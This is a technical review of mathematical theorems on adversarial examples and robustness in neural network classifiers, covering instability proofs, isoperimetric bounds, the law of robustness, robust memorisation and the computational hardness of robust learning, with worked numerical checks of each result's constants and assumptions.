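Bastounis and colleagues interpret the proof as showing that the root cause of instability is that a successful network picks up a feature that correlates well with the label but is itself unstable. Thesing, Antun and Hansen had already proposed a similar idea, which they called "false structures", in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019). They argued that networks learn these instead of the structures humans use, and that this explains both why deep learning succeeds and why it is vulnerable.

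In the constructed problem, the claim holds without any assumption about training. When the sample has more alternations than the network has flips, x₁ alone cannot give the right labels, so every fully accurate network must use x₂ somewhere. The proof gives no reason to expect the same of a network large enough to follow x₁, which could label the sample correctly with or without x₂.

Experiments have also found shared perturbations, called universal perturbations, that each fool a network on many inputs. Bastounis and colleagues credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and others with the first such experiments.

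### How many samples the theorem needs

The proof requires C to satisfy three inequalities:

C ≥ 64/c₁⁶, C ≥ 200 · (ln 8)^(3/2)/c₁^(3/2), and C ≥ 4 · (8c₂)²,

where c₁ = (1 − e^(−1/Z))/2 ≈ 0.159 and c₂ = 2/Z ≈ 0.766. The right-hand sides are about 3.96 million, 9,500 and 150, so C has to be about 4 million.

With C at that value, condition (2.3) requires more samples than any ordinary dataset contains. A network with a single hidden unit needs about 11 million samples. One hidden layer of 100 units needs about 4 billion, and two such layers need 3.96 million × 10,201^(3/2), or about 4 trillion. These figures are for q = 1, where the guarantee covers one data point. Covering 1,000 points with two layers of 100 units would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ samples.

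The required number of samples also depends on p. For p = 0.1, the first term in the condition alone requires about 4 billion samples, no matter how small the network is.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude from the condition that more training data cannot remove the instability and may make it worse. The condition depends only on the sum r + s, so there can be a single validation point and any number of training points, in which case the errors occur right next to training points. The conclusion is correct for the number of affected points, because the guaranteed q grows as (r + s)^(2/3). But the guaranteed share of the data falls as the sample grows, from one in 4 trillion at the start to one in 130 trillion when q reaches 1,000.

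C is large mostly because one step of the proof is loose. The proof requires the number of distinct points in the sample to be close to its average, so it bounds the variance of that number by the sample size n. But the variance is no larger than the average number of distinct points, which grows only as n^(2/3). Using this smaller bound would replace p^(−3) in the condition with a multiple of p^(−3/2).

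### A count without the large constants

The example itself does not need trillions of samples. A direct count over the distribution shows this.

Take any network that flips at most P times along the line where x₂ and all later coordinates are 0. Group the data points into the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on. The true label goes from 0 to 1 within each pair. After x₂ has been set to 0, the network gets both members right only if its own label rises from 0 to 1 between them, and it has to fall again before it can rise a second time. At most (P + 1)/2 pairs can therefore come out right. Every other pair contains at least one error, and its two members are equally probable. The network does best by getting the most common pairs right, which still leaves errors with a total probability of at least about

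0.54/√P.

For one hidden layer of 100 units, P is at most 101, so at least 5% of inputs get a wrong label once the cue is gone. For two such layers, at least 0.5% of inputs do. If the network was right on all the data, each of these errors is an adversarial example at a distance of δ. The bound holds for the distribution as a whole and for any weights, so it needs no sample condition.

Bastounis and colleagues write that if adversarial training makes a network of fixed size more stable, it must reduce the network's performance. In this problem, by the same count, a network that ignores the cue x₂ is wrong on at least 5% of the data if it has one hidden layer of 100 units, and on at least 0.5% if it has two such layers.

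Still, most inputs can be safe. Consider a network with hidden layers of 98 and 2 units. In the first layer, 96 units form bumps around the even points from k = 2 to 48, one unit passes on x₂, and one computes ReLU(x₁ − t), where t lies between the x₁ values of points 48 and 49. One unit of the second layer adds up the bumps. The other computes

ReLU(x₂/δ − B · ReLU(x₁ − t)),

and with a large enough B it outputs 0 at every point up to k = 48. The score is the sum of the two. This network is right on all the data, and at the points up to k = 48 no change of up to ε in the second coordinate affects it. Those points make up about 85% of the distribution. The heading that Bastounis and colleagues give to their first interpretation, that accurate deep learning methods "inevitably become unstable", is thus true only in the sense that some inputs, possibly rare ones, have adversarial examples.

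Adding depth weakens the counting argument much more than adding width does. Twenty hidden layers of 100 units allow up to about 10⁴⁰ pieces, so the guaranteed error falls to around 5 × 10^(−21), and condition (2.3) would require about 5 × 10⁶⁶ samples. The theorem therefore places no practical limit on networks of ordinary depth. This does not prove that a twenty-layer network can follow f_a, because the number of pieces is only an upper limit.

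### Two very different distances

Parts (ii) and (iii) make a real contrast only if they concern perturbations of the same size. Part (ii) allows any ε, but part (iii) applies only when ε is at most R, which is very small.

For 1,000 samples and p = 0.1, the formula gives R ≈ 4 × 10^(−43), although the theorem doesn't cover a sample this small. For two hidden layers of 100 units and the 4 trillion samples the theorem requires for them, split evenly between training and validation, R is about 2 × 10^(−80). Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it could not register such a change in x₁. R never exceeds about 4 × 10^(−54) for any architecture and sample the theorem allows, so part (iii) as stated never applies when ε = 8/255.

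R is this small partly because of the loose constant C again, which enters R to the fourth power and shrinks it by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁶. The rest comes from the example itself. Among n samples from this distribution, the largest k is typically of order n², and the distance to the nearest flip at k is of order 1/k², so the smallest distance in the sample is of order n^(−4). For 1,000 samples, the median of the largest k is about 2.4 million, and the true label flips within about 8 × 10^(−14) of that point. A classifier could be right throughout a larger ball around that point only if it reproduced the flips.

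The network ψ does better than part (iii) requires. It does not depend on x₂, so changing the cue does not affect it, and the perturbations in the proof of part (ii) move x₁ by less than R. So ψ is correct at every perturbed point in that proof, even for ε = 8/255. Small networks fail when the cue disappears while ψ does not, which is a sounder contrast than the one in the theorem's statement.

At that size, however, the choice of definition matters. For a = 1 and κ = 1/2, the true label flips within 8/255 of about 55% of the inputs. Errors for these inputs count as adversarial examples under the error-region definition but not under the label-constant one.

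The smallest distance in a sample also understates the typical distance to a true flip when the distribution's common points lie far from one. Averaged over the distribution with the same a and κ, the distance from a data point to the nearest true flip is about 0.05. *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (Liu and Hansen, 2025) develops a new measure of stability for classifiers, whose true labels jump at every class boundary.

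### "DL methods do not find them"

Bastounis and colleagues argue that stable and accurate networks exist and that "the problem is that DL methods do not find them". This wording suggests that the failure is in training.

Part (ii) of Theorem 2.2 covers every choice of weights for the given architecture, so it applies equally to networks from ordinary training, adversarial training, or a perfect search over all weights. None of these methods can find the stable network ψ, because it is far too large to belong to the set being searched. The theorem therefore limits the function class at a given size and does not describe how gradient descent behaves.

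Bastounis and colleagues reply, in the journal version too, that standard deep learning fixes the architecture first and then minimises a cost over its weights. If fixing the architecture is part of the method, the method fails to reach ψ, and no change to the cost function or the training data can help. They say that the theorem does not make the instability problem unsolvable, but that a solution has to change the methodology.

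The answer is a fair description of a single training run. But people usually know how much data they have when they choose an architecture, and the theorem depends on their not using that information. Suppose the rule is to take one hidden layer with as many units as there are samples. Condition (2.3) would then require r + s to be at least C(r + s + 1)^(3/2), which is impossible, so the theorem never applies. For 1,000 samples, such a layer also has more than enough units for a stable network that covers the sampled points, which takes about 350. As Bastounis and colleagues say, the architecture has to grow with the data, but this simple rule is enough, and it can be fixed before anyone sees the data.

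Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026) introduced the journal issue containing the paper with *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*, which also describes the result as a limit on each architecture. In their summary, for any fixed architecture there is a training set on which no network of that class can be both accurate and stable, although a higher-dimensional network can be. They do not repeat the claim that training fails to find such a network. Thesing had worked with Hansen on the "false structures" paper, so the editorial is not an outside assessment.

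### Whether the size must vary with the data

The paper first appeared in September 2021, and the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* published it online in November 2025. The theorem, its constants and the "do not find them" reading are the same in both versions. In the abstract, Bastounis and colleagues now specify ReLU networks, whereas in 2021 they referred to any training procedure for neural networks with a fixed architecture.

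The restriction matters because the argument counts affine pieces. It extends to close relatives such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, since that function also has just one kink. It fails for a network that may use the ceiling function. Let m = ⌈nx⌉. Then

2⌈m/2⌉ − m

is 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. Two ceiling units thus produce n stripes of equal width on [0,1], and n is only a weight. Changing it from ten to a billion adds no units.

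The same formula computes f_a itself when m = ⌈a/x₁⌉. With two ceilings and one division, it gives the right label for every x₁ above 0, whatever the sample size. This network does not use the cue, so removing the cue cannot lower its accuracy. The need for dimensions that vary with the data therefore comes from using ReLU units.

The result also does not depend on high dimension, because two coordinates are enough. Bastounis and colleagues contrast it with the work of Shafahi and colleagues, whose limits on stability depend on the number of dimensions.

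Theorem 2.2 leaves open the case where the chosen architecture does contain a stable and accurate network, which is the case its wording about finding would fit. Bastounis and Hansen pursue this case in a second theorem in the same paper, on networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute. They return to it in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023), which treats stable networks that share the architecture of unstable ones.

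## Proofs about every classifier and about the size of a robust network

The ceiling-function theorem applies only to networks that are too small for their problem. Other theorems hold for every classifier, whatever its size and however it was trained. They make assumptions about the data and rely on the fact that, in high-dimensional space, a region with a sizable share of the volume lies close to almost every point.

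### Isoperimetry on the cube

Let A be any region that fills at least half of the cube [0,1]^d, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the points more than ε away from A, in Euclidean distance, fill at most

1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)

of the cube. This bound does not depend on d, although the cube gets wider as d grows. For d = 3072, two random points are typically about 22.6 apart, while a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of only 1.74. At ε = 1.74 the bound is about 7 in a million. (Their theorem uses a simpler expression containing exp(−2πε²), but the lemma behind it gives exp(−πε²).)

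Mathematicians call such a result an isoperimetric inequality, after the classical theorem that a sphere has the smallest surface of all shapes with the same volume. A surrounding layer of thickness ε adds little volume to a region with little surface, and the inequality gives a lower bound on the added volume. In many dimensions even the smallest possible addition is large, because most points lie near the middle in any given direction, as with the linear classifier's weighted sum of random pixels.

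Now suppose that the probability density of class c never exceeds U_c, where a density of 1 everywhere means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose also that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube. Call a point of class c safe if the classifier labels it correctly and changes its label nowhere within ε. Every safe point is more than ε away from the region with other labels, and that region fills at least half of the cube. The safe share of the class is therefore at most

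U_c · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)).

At ε = 1.74 the theorem gives a guarantee only if U_c is below about 150,000. A class spread evenly over a smaller cube of side 0.996 has a density of 0.996^(−3072), or about 220,000, so narrowing the range of every pixel by 0.4% is enough to make the theorem guarantee nothing.

The theorem also cannot apply to classes that lie more than 2ε apart. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is then right throughout every ball of radius ε around a point in a class, so U_c must be too large for the guarantee. If two classes each fill half of the cube, U_c is 2 and almost no point is safe. But almost every point then also lies within ε of the true class boundary, so even the perfect classifier counts as vulnerable under Shafahi and colleagues' definition.

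For l-infinity perturbations the guarantee is much weaker. Extending the half of the cube where x₁ is below 1/2 by 8/255 in l-infinity distance raises its volume from 0.5 to 0.5314. The theorem guarantees 0.5313, so there is almost no room for a better bound. The guarantee improves when there are many classes. If each of 1,000 classes is spread evenly over an equal part of the cube, and the classifier gives each label the same volume, at least 23% of each class is misclassified or within 8/255 of another label.

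### Why Shafahi and colleagues point to the data

Since the bound on the cube holds for every classifier, any vulnerability it proves must come from the data distribution. Shafahi and colleagues also argue that the distribution, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability in practice.

They start with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and replace each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by b² without making the digits harder to recognise. They prove that the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. The Euclidean length of the image grows by the same factor, so increasing the dimension alone doesn't change the fundamental limit relative to the image's length.

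In their experiments, however, ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and they attribute this to the weakness of the training process. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss. With this method, the size of the perturbation that the classifiers tolerated doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

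Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both problems have ten classes and nearly the same dimension (3136 and 3072), but the CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to density, because neighbouring pixels in the CIFAR-10 photographs are less strongly correlated, which makes the classes more spread out and U_c smaller.

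This is evidence that the dataset matters, but it does not show that CIFAR-10 is near a limit that applies to every classifier. As Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows U_c for real images. Adversarial training may also find worse solutions on photographs than on digits. The enlarged digits show that training can make a classifier far more vulnerable than the data require.

### Two spheres and a small error rate

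In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) apply isoperimetry to a problem with separated classes. The inputs lie on two spheres centered at the origin, one of radius 1 with label 0 and one of radius 1.3 with label 1. Any prediction of 1 on the inner sphere is therefore a mistake.

Let q be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier labels correctly, at least 1/2 and less than 1. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average Euclidean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

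Φ⁻¹(q)/√d.

The errors are furthest from a typical point when they form a single round cap. But most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, whichever pole one chooses, and even a cap with very little area extends nearly to the equator. In 500 dimensions, the edge of the cap is about 0.14 from the equator at an error rate of one in a thousand, and about 0.23 away at one in ten million. The error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100 billion for this distance to reach 0.3, the gap between the spheres.

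Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that searched only along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The theorem derives vulnerability from a non-zero error rate. A classifier that puts the boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors and has no adversarial examples within 0.15 of either sphere, so robustness is possible on this data. The network's output also doesn't have to oscillate, since the cap has a flat boundary. The same conclusion would hold for photographs only if each class had a similar geometry, which the theorem does not address.

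### The law of robustness

None of these results involves the number of weights. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows how many weights a network needs to fit noisy data smoothly.

The data are n independent pairs of an input in d dimensions and a label between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy: even when the input is known, the label has an average variance σ² above zero. The functions have p adjustable parameters of at most polynomial size, and small changes in the parameters change the output only slightly. Then, with high probability, every function whose mean squared training error is below σ² by a fixed amount τ has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at least order

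(τ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. For a network with D layers the proof gives √(nd/(Dp)), although the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' separate Lipschitz bounds stays polynomial.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of −1 and 1 and an exact fit. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Isoperimetry for the inputs means that f(x) is further than t from its average with probability at most

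2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. On each point with that label, f is therefore right with a probability of at most order exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. About half of the n points have that label, so the chance that f fits all the data is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

A network with p bounded parameters can represent many functions, and only one of them has to fit. Rounding the parameters to a fine grid leaves about exp(p) functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

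The noise matters because a smooth function can fit any number of points if the labels follow it exactly. A linear rule, for example, needs only d + 1 parameters. When the labels are noisy, a function whose training error is below the noise level must also fit the random part. The law therefore doesn't apply to a training run that stops before it fits the noise.

Isoperimetry matters because it prevents a smooth function from taking both values often. It holds for Gaussian inputs and for uniform inputs on a sphere or cube, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Without it, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that p of order n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region. For MNIST, 60,000^(1/784) is about 1.01, so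 this bound is almost trivial.

The law in its original form cannot be improved by much. When the inputs are well spread, a function can fit the data with a smooth bump on each of the n points, scaled to that point's label. This function has n(d + 1) parameters and a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d.

A smooth fit thus requires p of order nd. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, nd is 4.7 × 10⁷. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3072, it is 1.5 × 10⁸. If p equals n, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √784 = 28 for MNIST and √3072 ≈ 55 for CIFAR-10, with the inputs scaled to a diameter of about 1. These figures leave out constants and logarithms and treat every pixel value as a separate dimension.

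Bubeck and Sellke doubt that the number of pixels is the right dimension. They discuss an experiment by Madry and others in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million, well below the 47 million that the pixel count implies. They suggest an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. By similar reasoning, they estimate that ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, which would make the robust networks of the time too small. They call this comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiment measured robust test accuracy under l-infinity perturbations, whereas the law concerns training error and Euclidean steepness.

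### Class stability

Rescaling a score around its threshold changes its Lipschitz constant but none of the labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with class stability, a measure adapted from the work of Liu and Hansen. The class stability S(f) of a classifier f is its average Euclidean margin over the data distribution. It depends only on the labels, so it also applies to classifiers without a continuous score.

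Their Corollary 6 concerns a finite set F of classifiers and defines p as the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers in it. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c. The best classifier in F still has an error rate R* of at least ε on new data, because of noisy labels or because no classifier in F fits the problem exactly. (Here ε is an error rate, not the size of a perturbation.) With p at least n, n large enough, and mild conditions on the shape of the regions, every classifier in F whose training error is at most R* − ε satisfies, with high probability,

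S(f) < max{ (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · ln(6K/ε)) },

where K is an absolute constant. When p is close to n, the average margin is at most of order 1/√d. Keeping it at a fixed size as d grows takes p of order nd, just as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

The restriction to finite sets matters little for a network on a computer. If each weight takes 32 bits, a network with P weights can compute at most 2^(32P) classifiers, so p is at most about 22P. For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar result, Corollary 15, about the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz inequality gives that ratio as a lower bound on the margin.

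The result does not give a threshold for any real dataset, because K is unspecified. On the ordinary pixel scale, where the cube has side 1, distances are √d times larger and the first term becomes a constant times √(p/n). With p = n, the corollary limits the average margin to a constant, but does not determine whether that constant is below 1.74, the distance that corresponds to 8/255 per pixel. A minority of points can also have very small margins even when the average is large.

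To test the prediction, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, with widths from 128 to 1024 on CIFAR-10. Every network they compared reached at least 99% training accuracy. They left out the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of width 128 because it fell short of that even after 400 epochs. They estimated each margin by enlarging an adversarial perturbation until the label changed.

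Class stability rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy, although the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the trend persisted when a step function replaced the ReLU, which makes the score discontinuous.

All the fully connected networks had fewer than nd weights. A network with eight hidden layers of 2048 units has about 3.1 × 10⁷ weights on MNIST and 3.6 × 10⁷ on CIFAR-10, or 66% and 23% of nd. So the experiment shows a gradual improvement below the predicted size but does not test what happens at that size. It also cannot separate the limits of a small network from the effects of training, because the narrow networks might have had larger margins with different weights.

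### Fitting points together with the balls around them

Researchers also study directly how large a ReLU network must be to label N given points correctly, together with every point in a ball around each. They call this robust memorisation. It doesn't guarantee correct labels on new inputs outside the balls, and it allows the score to be steep between them.

The difficulty depends on the size of the balls relative to the separation, the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) defines ρ as the radius of the balls divided by half the separation. At ρ = 1, the closest balls with different labels touch, so no continuous score can label every ball correctly. Rescaling the data multiplies the radius and the separation by the same factor, so only ρ matters.

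If a network has to fit only the N points themselves, and not a ball around each, on the order of √N parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 points, √N is about 224. Random labels for these points contain 50,000 bits, so each of 224 parameters would have to store a couple of hundred bits. Kim and colleagues show that the same order of parameters is still enough for very small balls, with ρ up to 1/(5N√d).

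Their network first projects the data onto about log N dimensions, divides that space into a grid and gives each cell a whole number. It then computes the label from this number. Neighbouring numbers can have different labels, so the label may flip up to N − 1 times along the sequence. This rapid oscillation lets a small network fit the data, and the label stays the same within each ball because the balls are small enough to fit inside the cells.

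This projection fails for larger balls. Projecting from d dimensions to m can shrink the separation by a factor of order √(m/d), while each ball keeps its radius, so the balls stay apart only if m is at least of order ρ²d. Each layer of width m has about m² weights, so about N such layers take on the order of Nd²ρ⁴ parameters when ρ is above 1/(5√d). Between the two ranges, Kim and colleagues need about N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) parameters and allow an arbitrarily small share of each ball to be mislabeled.

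They also prove that some datasets require at least order

(ρ² · min{N, d} + 1) · d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d} · √N

parameters. The first term comes from a simple example with d + 1 points: the origin has one label, and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes have the other. If the first hidden layer has m units and m is less than d, there is a subspace of at least d − m dimensions along which a change in the input does not affect the network at all. The squared distances of the d axis points from this subspace add up to at most m, so at least one point is within √(m/d) of it. If that distance is less than ρ, the ball around this point and the ball around the origin contain two inputs that the network cannot distinguish. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units, each with d weights.

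For N = 50,000 and d = 3072, the numbers for CIFAR-10, the two bounds give the following orders of magnitude with constants and logarithms left out:

| ρ | Some dataset needs at least | Enough for every dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 6 × 10³ | 5 × 10⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 8 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

Both bounds rise with ρ, but at ρ = 0.5 they still differ by four orders of magnitude. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, had given a much smaller upper bound for ρ below 1/2, Nd up to logarithmic factors, or about 1.5 × 10⁸ here. They count only non-zero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices.

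These bounds use Euclidean distance. For l-infinity balls, Kim and colleagues prove that some datasets need a first hidden layer of at least min{N − 1, d} units whenever ρ is above 1/2. With CIFAR-10's N and d, the minimum is 3072 units, which means 9.4 million weights in the first layer alone. They credit Yu and others with an earlier 2024 version, which held only when ρ was at least 0.8 and there were more data points than dimensions.

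Depth can replace much of the width if the balls are small. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that the width has to grow only with the logarithm of N to keep the radius independent of N. For 50,000 points in 3072 dimensions, its construction with width 50 gives the correct label throughout a Euclidean ball around each point, with a radius of about 0.08% of the separation. The paper's matching lower bound contains the constant 2416, so for this N it rules out only networks of width 1 or 2. A deep enough network of width d + 6 or more can memorize the points robustly at any Euclidean radius below half the separation.

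The memorisation bounds are consistent with the law of robustness, even where they allow fewer than nd parameters. The law limits the steepness of the score everywhere and assumes weights of moderate size, whereas a memorising network may have a score that rises steeply between the balls and may use very precise weights.

### From training points to new inputs

A network that labels every training point and its surroundings correctly can still fail on new points. More and colleagues show this for squared error, using a function with Lipschitz constant L that fits noisy training labels exactly. A perturbation of length r can raise its training error to at most (Lr)². Its error on new data is at least σ², the variance of the label noise, because nobody can predict the noise. If Lr is smaller than σ, the function looks more robust on the training data than it is on new data.

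Li and colleagues prove a much larger difference in the worst case, without label noise. About Nd non-zero weights are enough for robust training, but low robust error on new inputs can require a number of weights exponential in d. This remains true when a flat boundary separates the two classes, and for arbitrarily small perturbations.

A problem can be easy without perturbations and hard with them. Suppose each of the 2^(d−1) corners of a cube in d − 1 dimensions has a random label, and an added last coordinate is very slightly positive for label 1 and negative by the same amount for label 0. A single linear unit can compute the label from the last coordinate. But a tiny perturbation erases this difference, as it erases the cue in the ceiling-function problem, so a robust network has to compute the label from the other coordinates. The corners are at least 1 apart, so a robust classifier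 exists, but getting even most of the random labels right takes exponentially many weights.

Real images may not be this irregular. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface within the larger space, the required size is exponential in k instead of d. They conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy because of this limit on the function class, not because of poor training algorithms. The theorem is consistent with that conjecture, but it applies to the hardest distributions and doesn't give a size for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also cite measurements showing that the distance between image classes is much larger than the usual perturbation size. This separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that a network of practical size can compute it.

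### When the network is large enough

Under a theorem's assumptions about the data, no network smaller than its lower bound on size can be robust. A larger network may or may not be robust. An upper bound such as Nd²ρ⁴ guarantees that some choice of weights makes a network of that size robust, but the same architecture can also compute functions with tiny margins. According to von Berg and colleagues, it is still unknown whether enough parameters and a suitable training method would together ensure robustness for classifiers.

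Gilmer and colleagues observed both outcomes in one architecture on their two spheres. They replaced the ReLU network with a network of 1,000 hidden units that square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network classifies both spheres perfectly if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When they trained it on a stream of 50 million new points, all the coefficients ended up in this range and the network had no adversarial examples.

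When they limited the training set to one million points, most of the coefficients fell outside the range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, but it had adversarial examples. In a third run, they started from weights that classified both spheres perfectly and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The network had 500,002 weights in all three runs, so its size cannot explain the difference.

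## Proofs that a robust network can exist and not be found

An architecture may contain a robust network that training never reaches. The search may take too much computation, or a fragile network may have an equally low loss. The training inputs may also be too imprecise to determine which network fits them. Researchers have proved that each can happen, though always on problems they constructed for the proofs.

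### Enough data, too much computation

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers four possible reasons why every known classifier has adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper argues that the obstacle could be computation and is probably not data.

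A short counting argument bounds the data needed to find a robust classifier. Suppose a finite list F contains a classifier that gives the right label to every point within ε of any input. The learner tries every classifier on the list, counts a training input as an error if any point within ε of it gets the wrong label, and keeps the classifier with the fewest errors. Up to a constant factor, about ln|F|/δ samples are enough to find one that is robust on all but a share δ of new inputs. For a list of 2^1000 classifiers and δ = 1%, that is about 70,000 samples, but no computer could try 2^1000 classifiers one by one.

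*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proved that robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The result compares the worst cases over all data distributions and holds for any choice of allowed perturbations. Like the count above, it bounds the number of samples but not the computing time.

### Two classes with the same averages

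To show that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues needed two classes that lie apart but agree on many averages. In a small example on a line, class 0 takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. Class 1 takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. From left to right, the labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Yet in both classes x has mean 0 and variance 1, and x³ has mean 0, as for a standard normal variable. The classes first differ in the average of x⁴, which is 1 for class 0 and 3 for class 1.

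Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method for computing Gaussian averages from a few points, extends the example. For every m, it gives m points and a probability for each, so that the first 2m − 1 moments (the averages of x, x², and so on up to x^(2m−1)) match those of the standard normal distribution. Class 0 uses the m points and class 1 uses the m + 1 points given by the next rule. The two sets interleave, so the label flips 2m times. With m = 10, the classes share their first 19 moments, the label flips 20 times between −5.2 and 5.2, and the closest points with different labels are 0.33 apart.

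If two classes share their first 19 moments, the label must flip between them at least 20 times. If it flipped only 19 times, some polynomial of degree 19 would be positive on class 1 and negative on class 0. Its average would then differ between the classes, but the shared moments make the two averages equal.

Bubeck and colleagues blur the points with a little Gaussian noise, which leaves the shared moments unchanged, and hide the pattern along a random direction u in d dimensions. The projection u·x of each point x follows the distribution for that point's class. In every direction perpendicular to u, both classes are standard normal. Each class then fills a stack of thin slabs, and the slabs of the two classes alternate along u.

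Neighbouring slabs are only about 1/√m apart, so one direction gives little robustness. With k perpendicular hidden directions, typical inputs from different classes differ by at least about 1/√m in most of those directions, so their Euclidean distance is at least of order √(k/m). This distance can be made arbitrarily large by choosing k sufficiently larger than m.

A ReLU network of moderate size can classify these data robustly. For each hidden direction, on the order of m units can compute a piecewise linear function that is 1 on the slabs of class 1 and −1 on those of class 0. The network adds up the k functions and outputs class 1 if the total is positive. A perturbation must change many projections to reverse the sign of the total, so the network is robust up to a distance of order √(k/m), even though the total oscillates in every hidden direction.

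### Learning from averages alone

A statistical query algorithm learns from approximate averages instead of individual examples. It submits a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h(x) in each class, with an error of up to τ. It can use the answers to choose its next query. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries. Bubeck and colleagues count most standard learning methods as statistical query algorithms, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

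Such an algorithm has trouble finding the slabs because any product of at most 2m − 1 coordinates has the same average in both classes. The classes therefore have the same means, variances and correlations. Only a higher-order query can reveal a difference, and only if it points in nearly the right direction.

Suppose there is a single hidden direction u, and a query depends on the projection of x onto another unit vector v. Any difference at order l is then multiplied by (u·v)^l. For m = 10, the first difference appears at order 20. In 3072 dimensions, u·v is typically about 1/55 for a random v, and its twentieth power is about 10^(−35). Detecting a difference that small would take on the order of 10^70 examples.

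A query with v close to u would succeed, but there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions to try. Each query can detect only a tiny share of them, and for all the others the oracle can answer as if the distribution were an ordinary Gaussian. The full proof makes the same argument for k hidden directions. It bounds a correlation between the distributions for different choices of directions, which would not be finite without the blurring. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), later work proves hardness from matching moments alone.

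So far the task is hard even without perturbations. To make it easy for a non-robust classifier, Bubeck and colleagues add one more coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. Like the cue in the ceiling-function problem, this coordinate lets a simple classifier, here a linear one, label all the data correctly, but a perturbation slightly larger than ρ/2 can change its label.

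For any fixed radius M, they obtain a task with these properties:

- An efficient algorithm can learn an accurate linear classifier.
- A classifier that is robust at radius M exists, and a number of samples polynomial in d determines it.
- A statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that is robust at any radius above ρ, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

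The radius can grow with the dimension as (ln d)^0.49 if the answers are slightly less precise. For d = 3072 this is about 2.8, leaving out constants, while a typical input has length 55. Multiplying every input by a matrix with entries of 1 and −1 extends the proof to l-infinity perturbations. The radius stays the same, but each coordinate becomes about √d times larger, so the allowed change is small compared with the coordinates.

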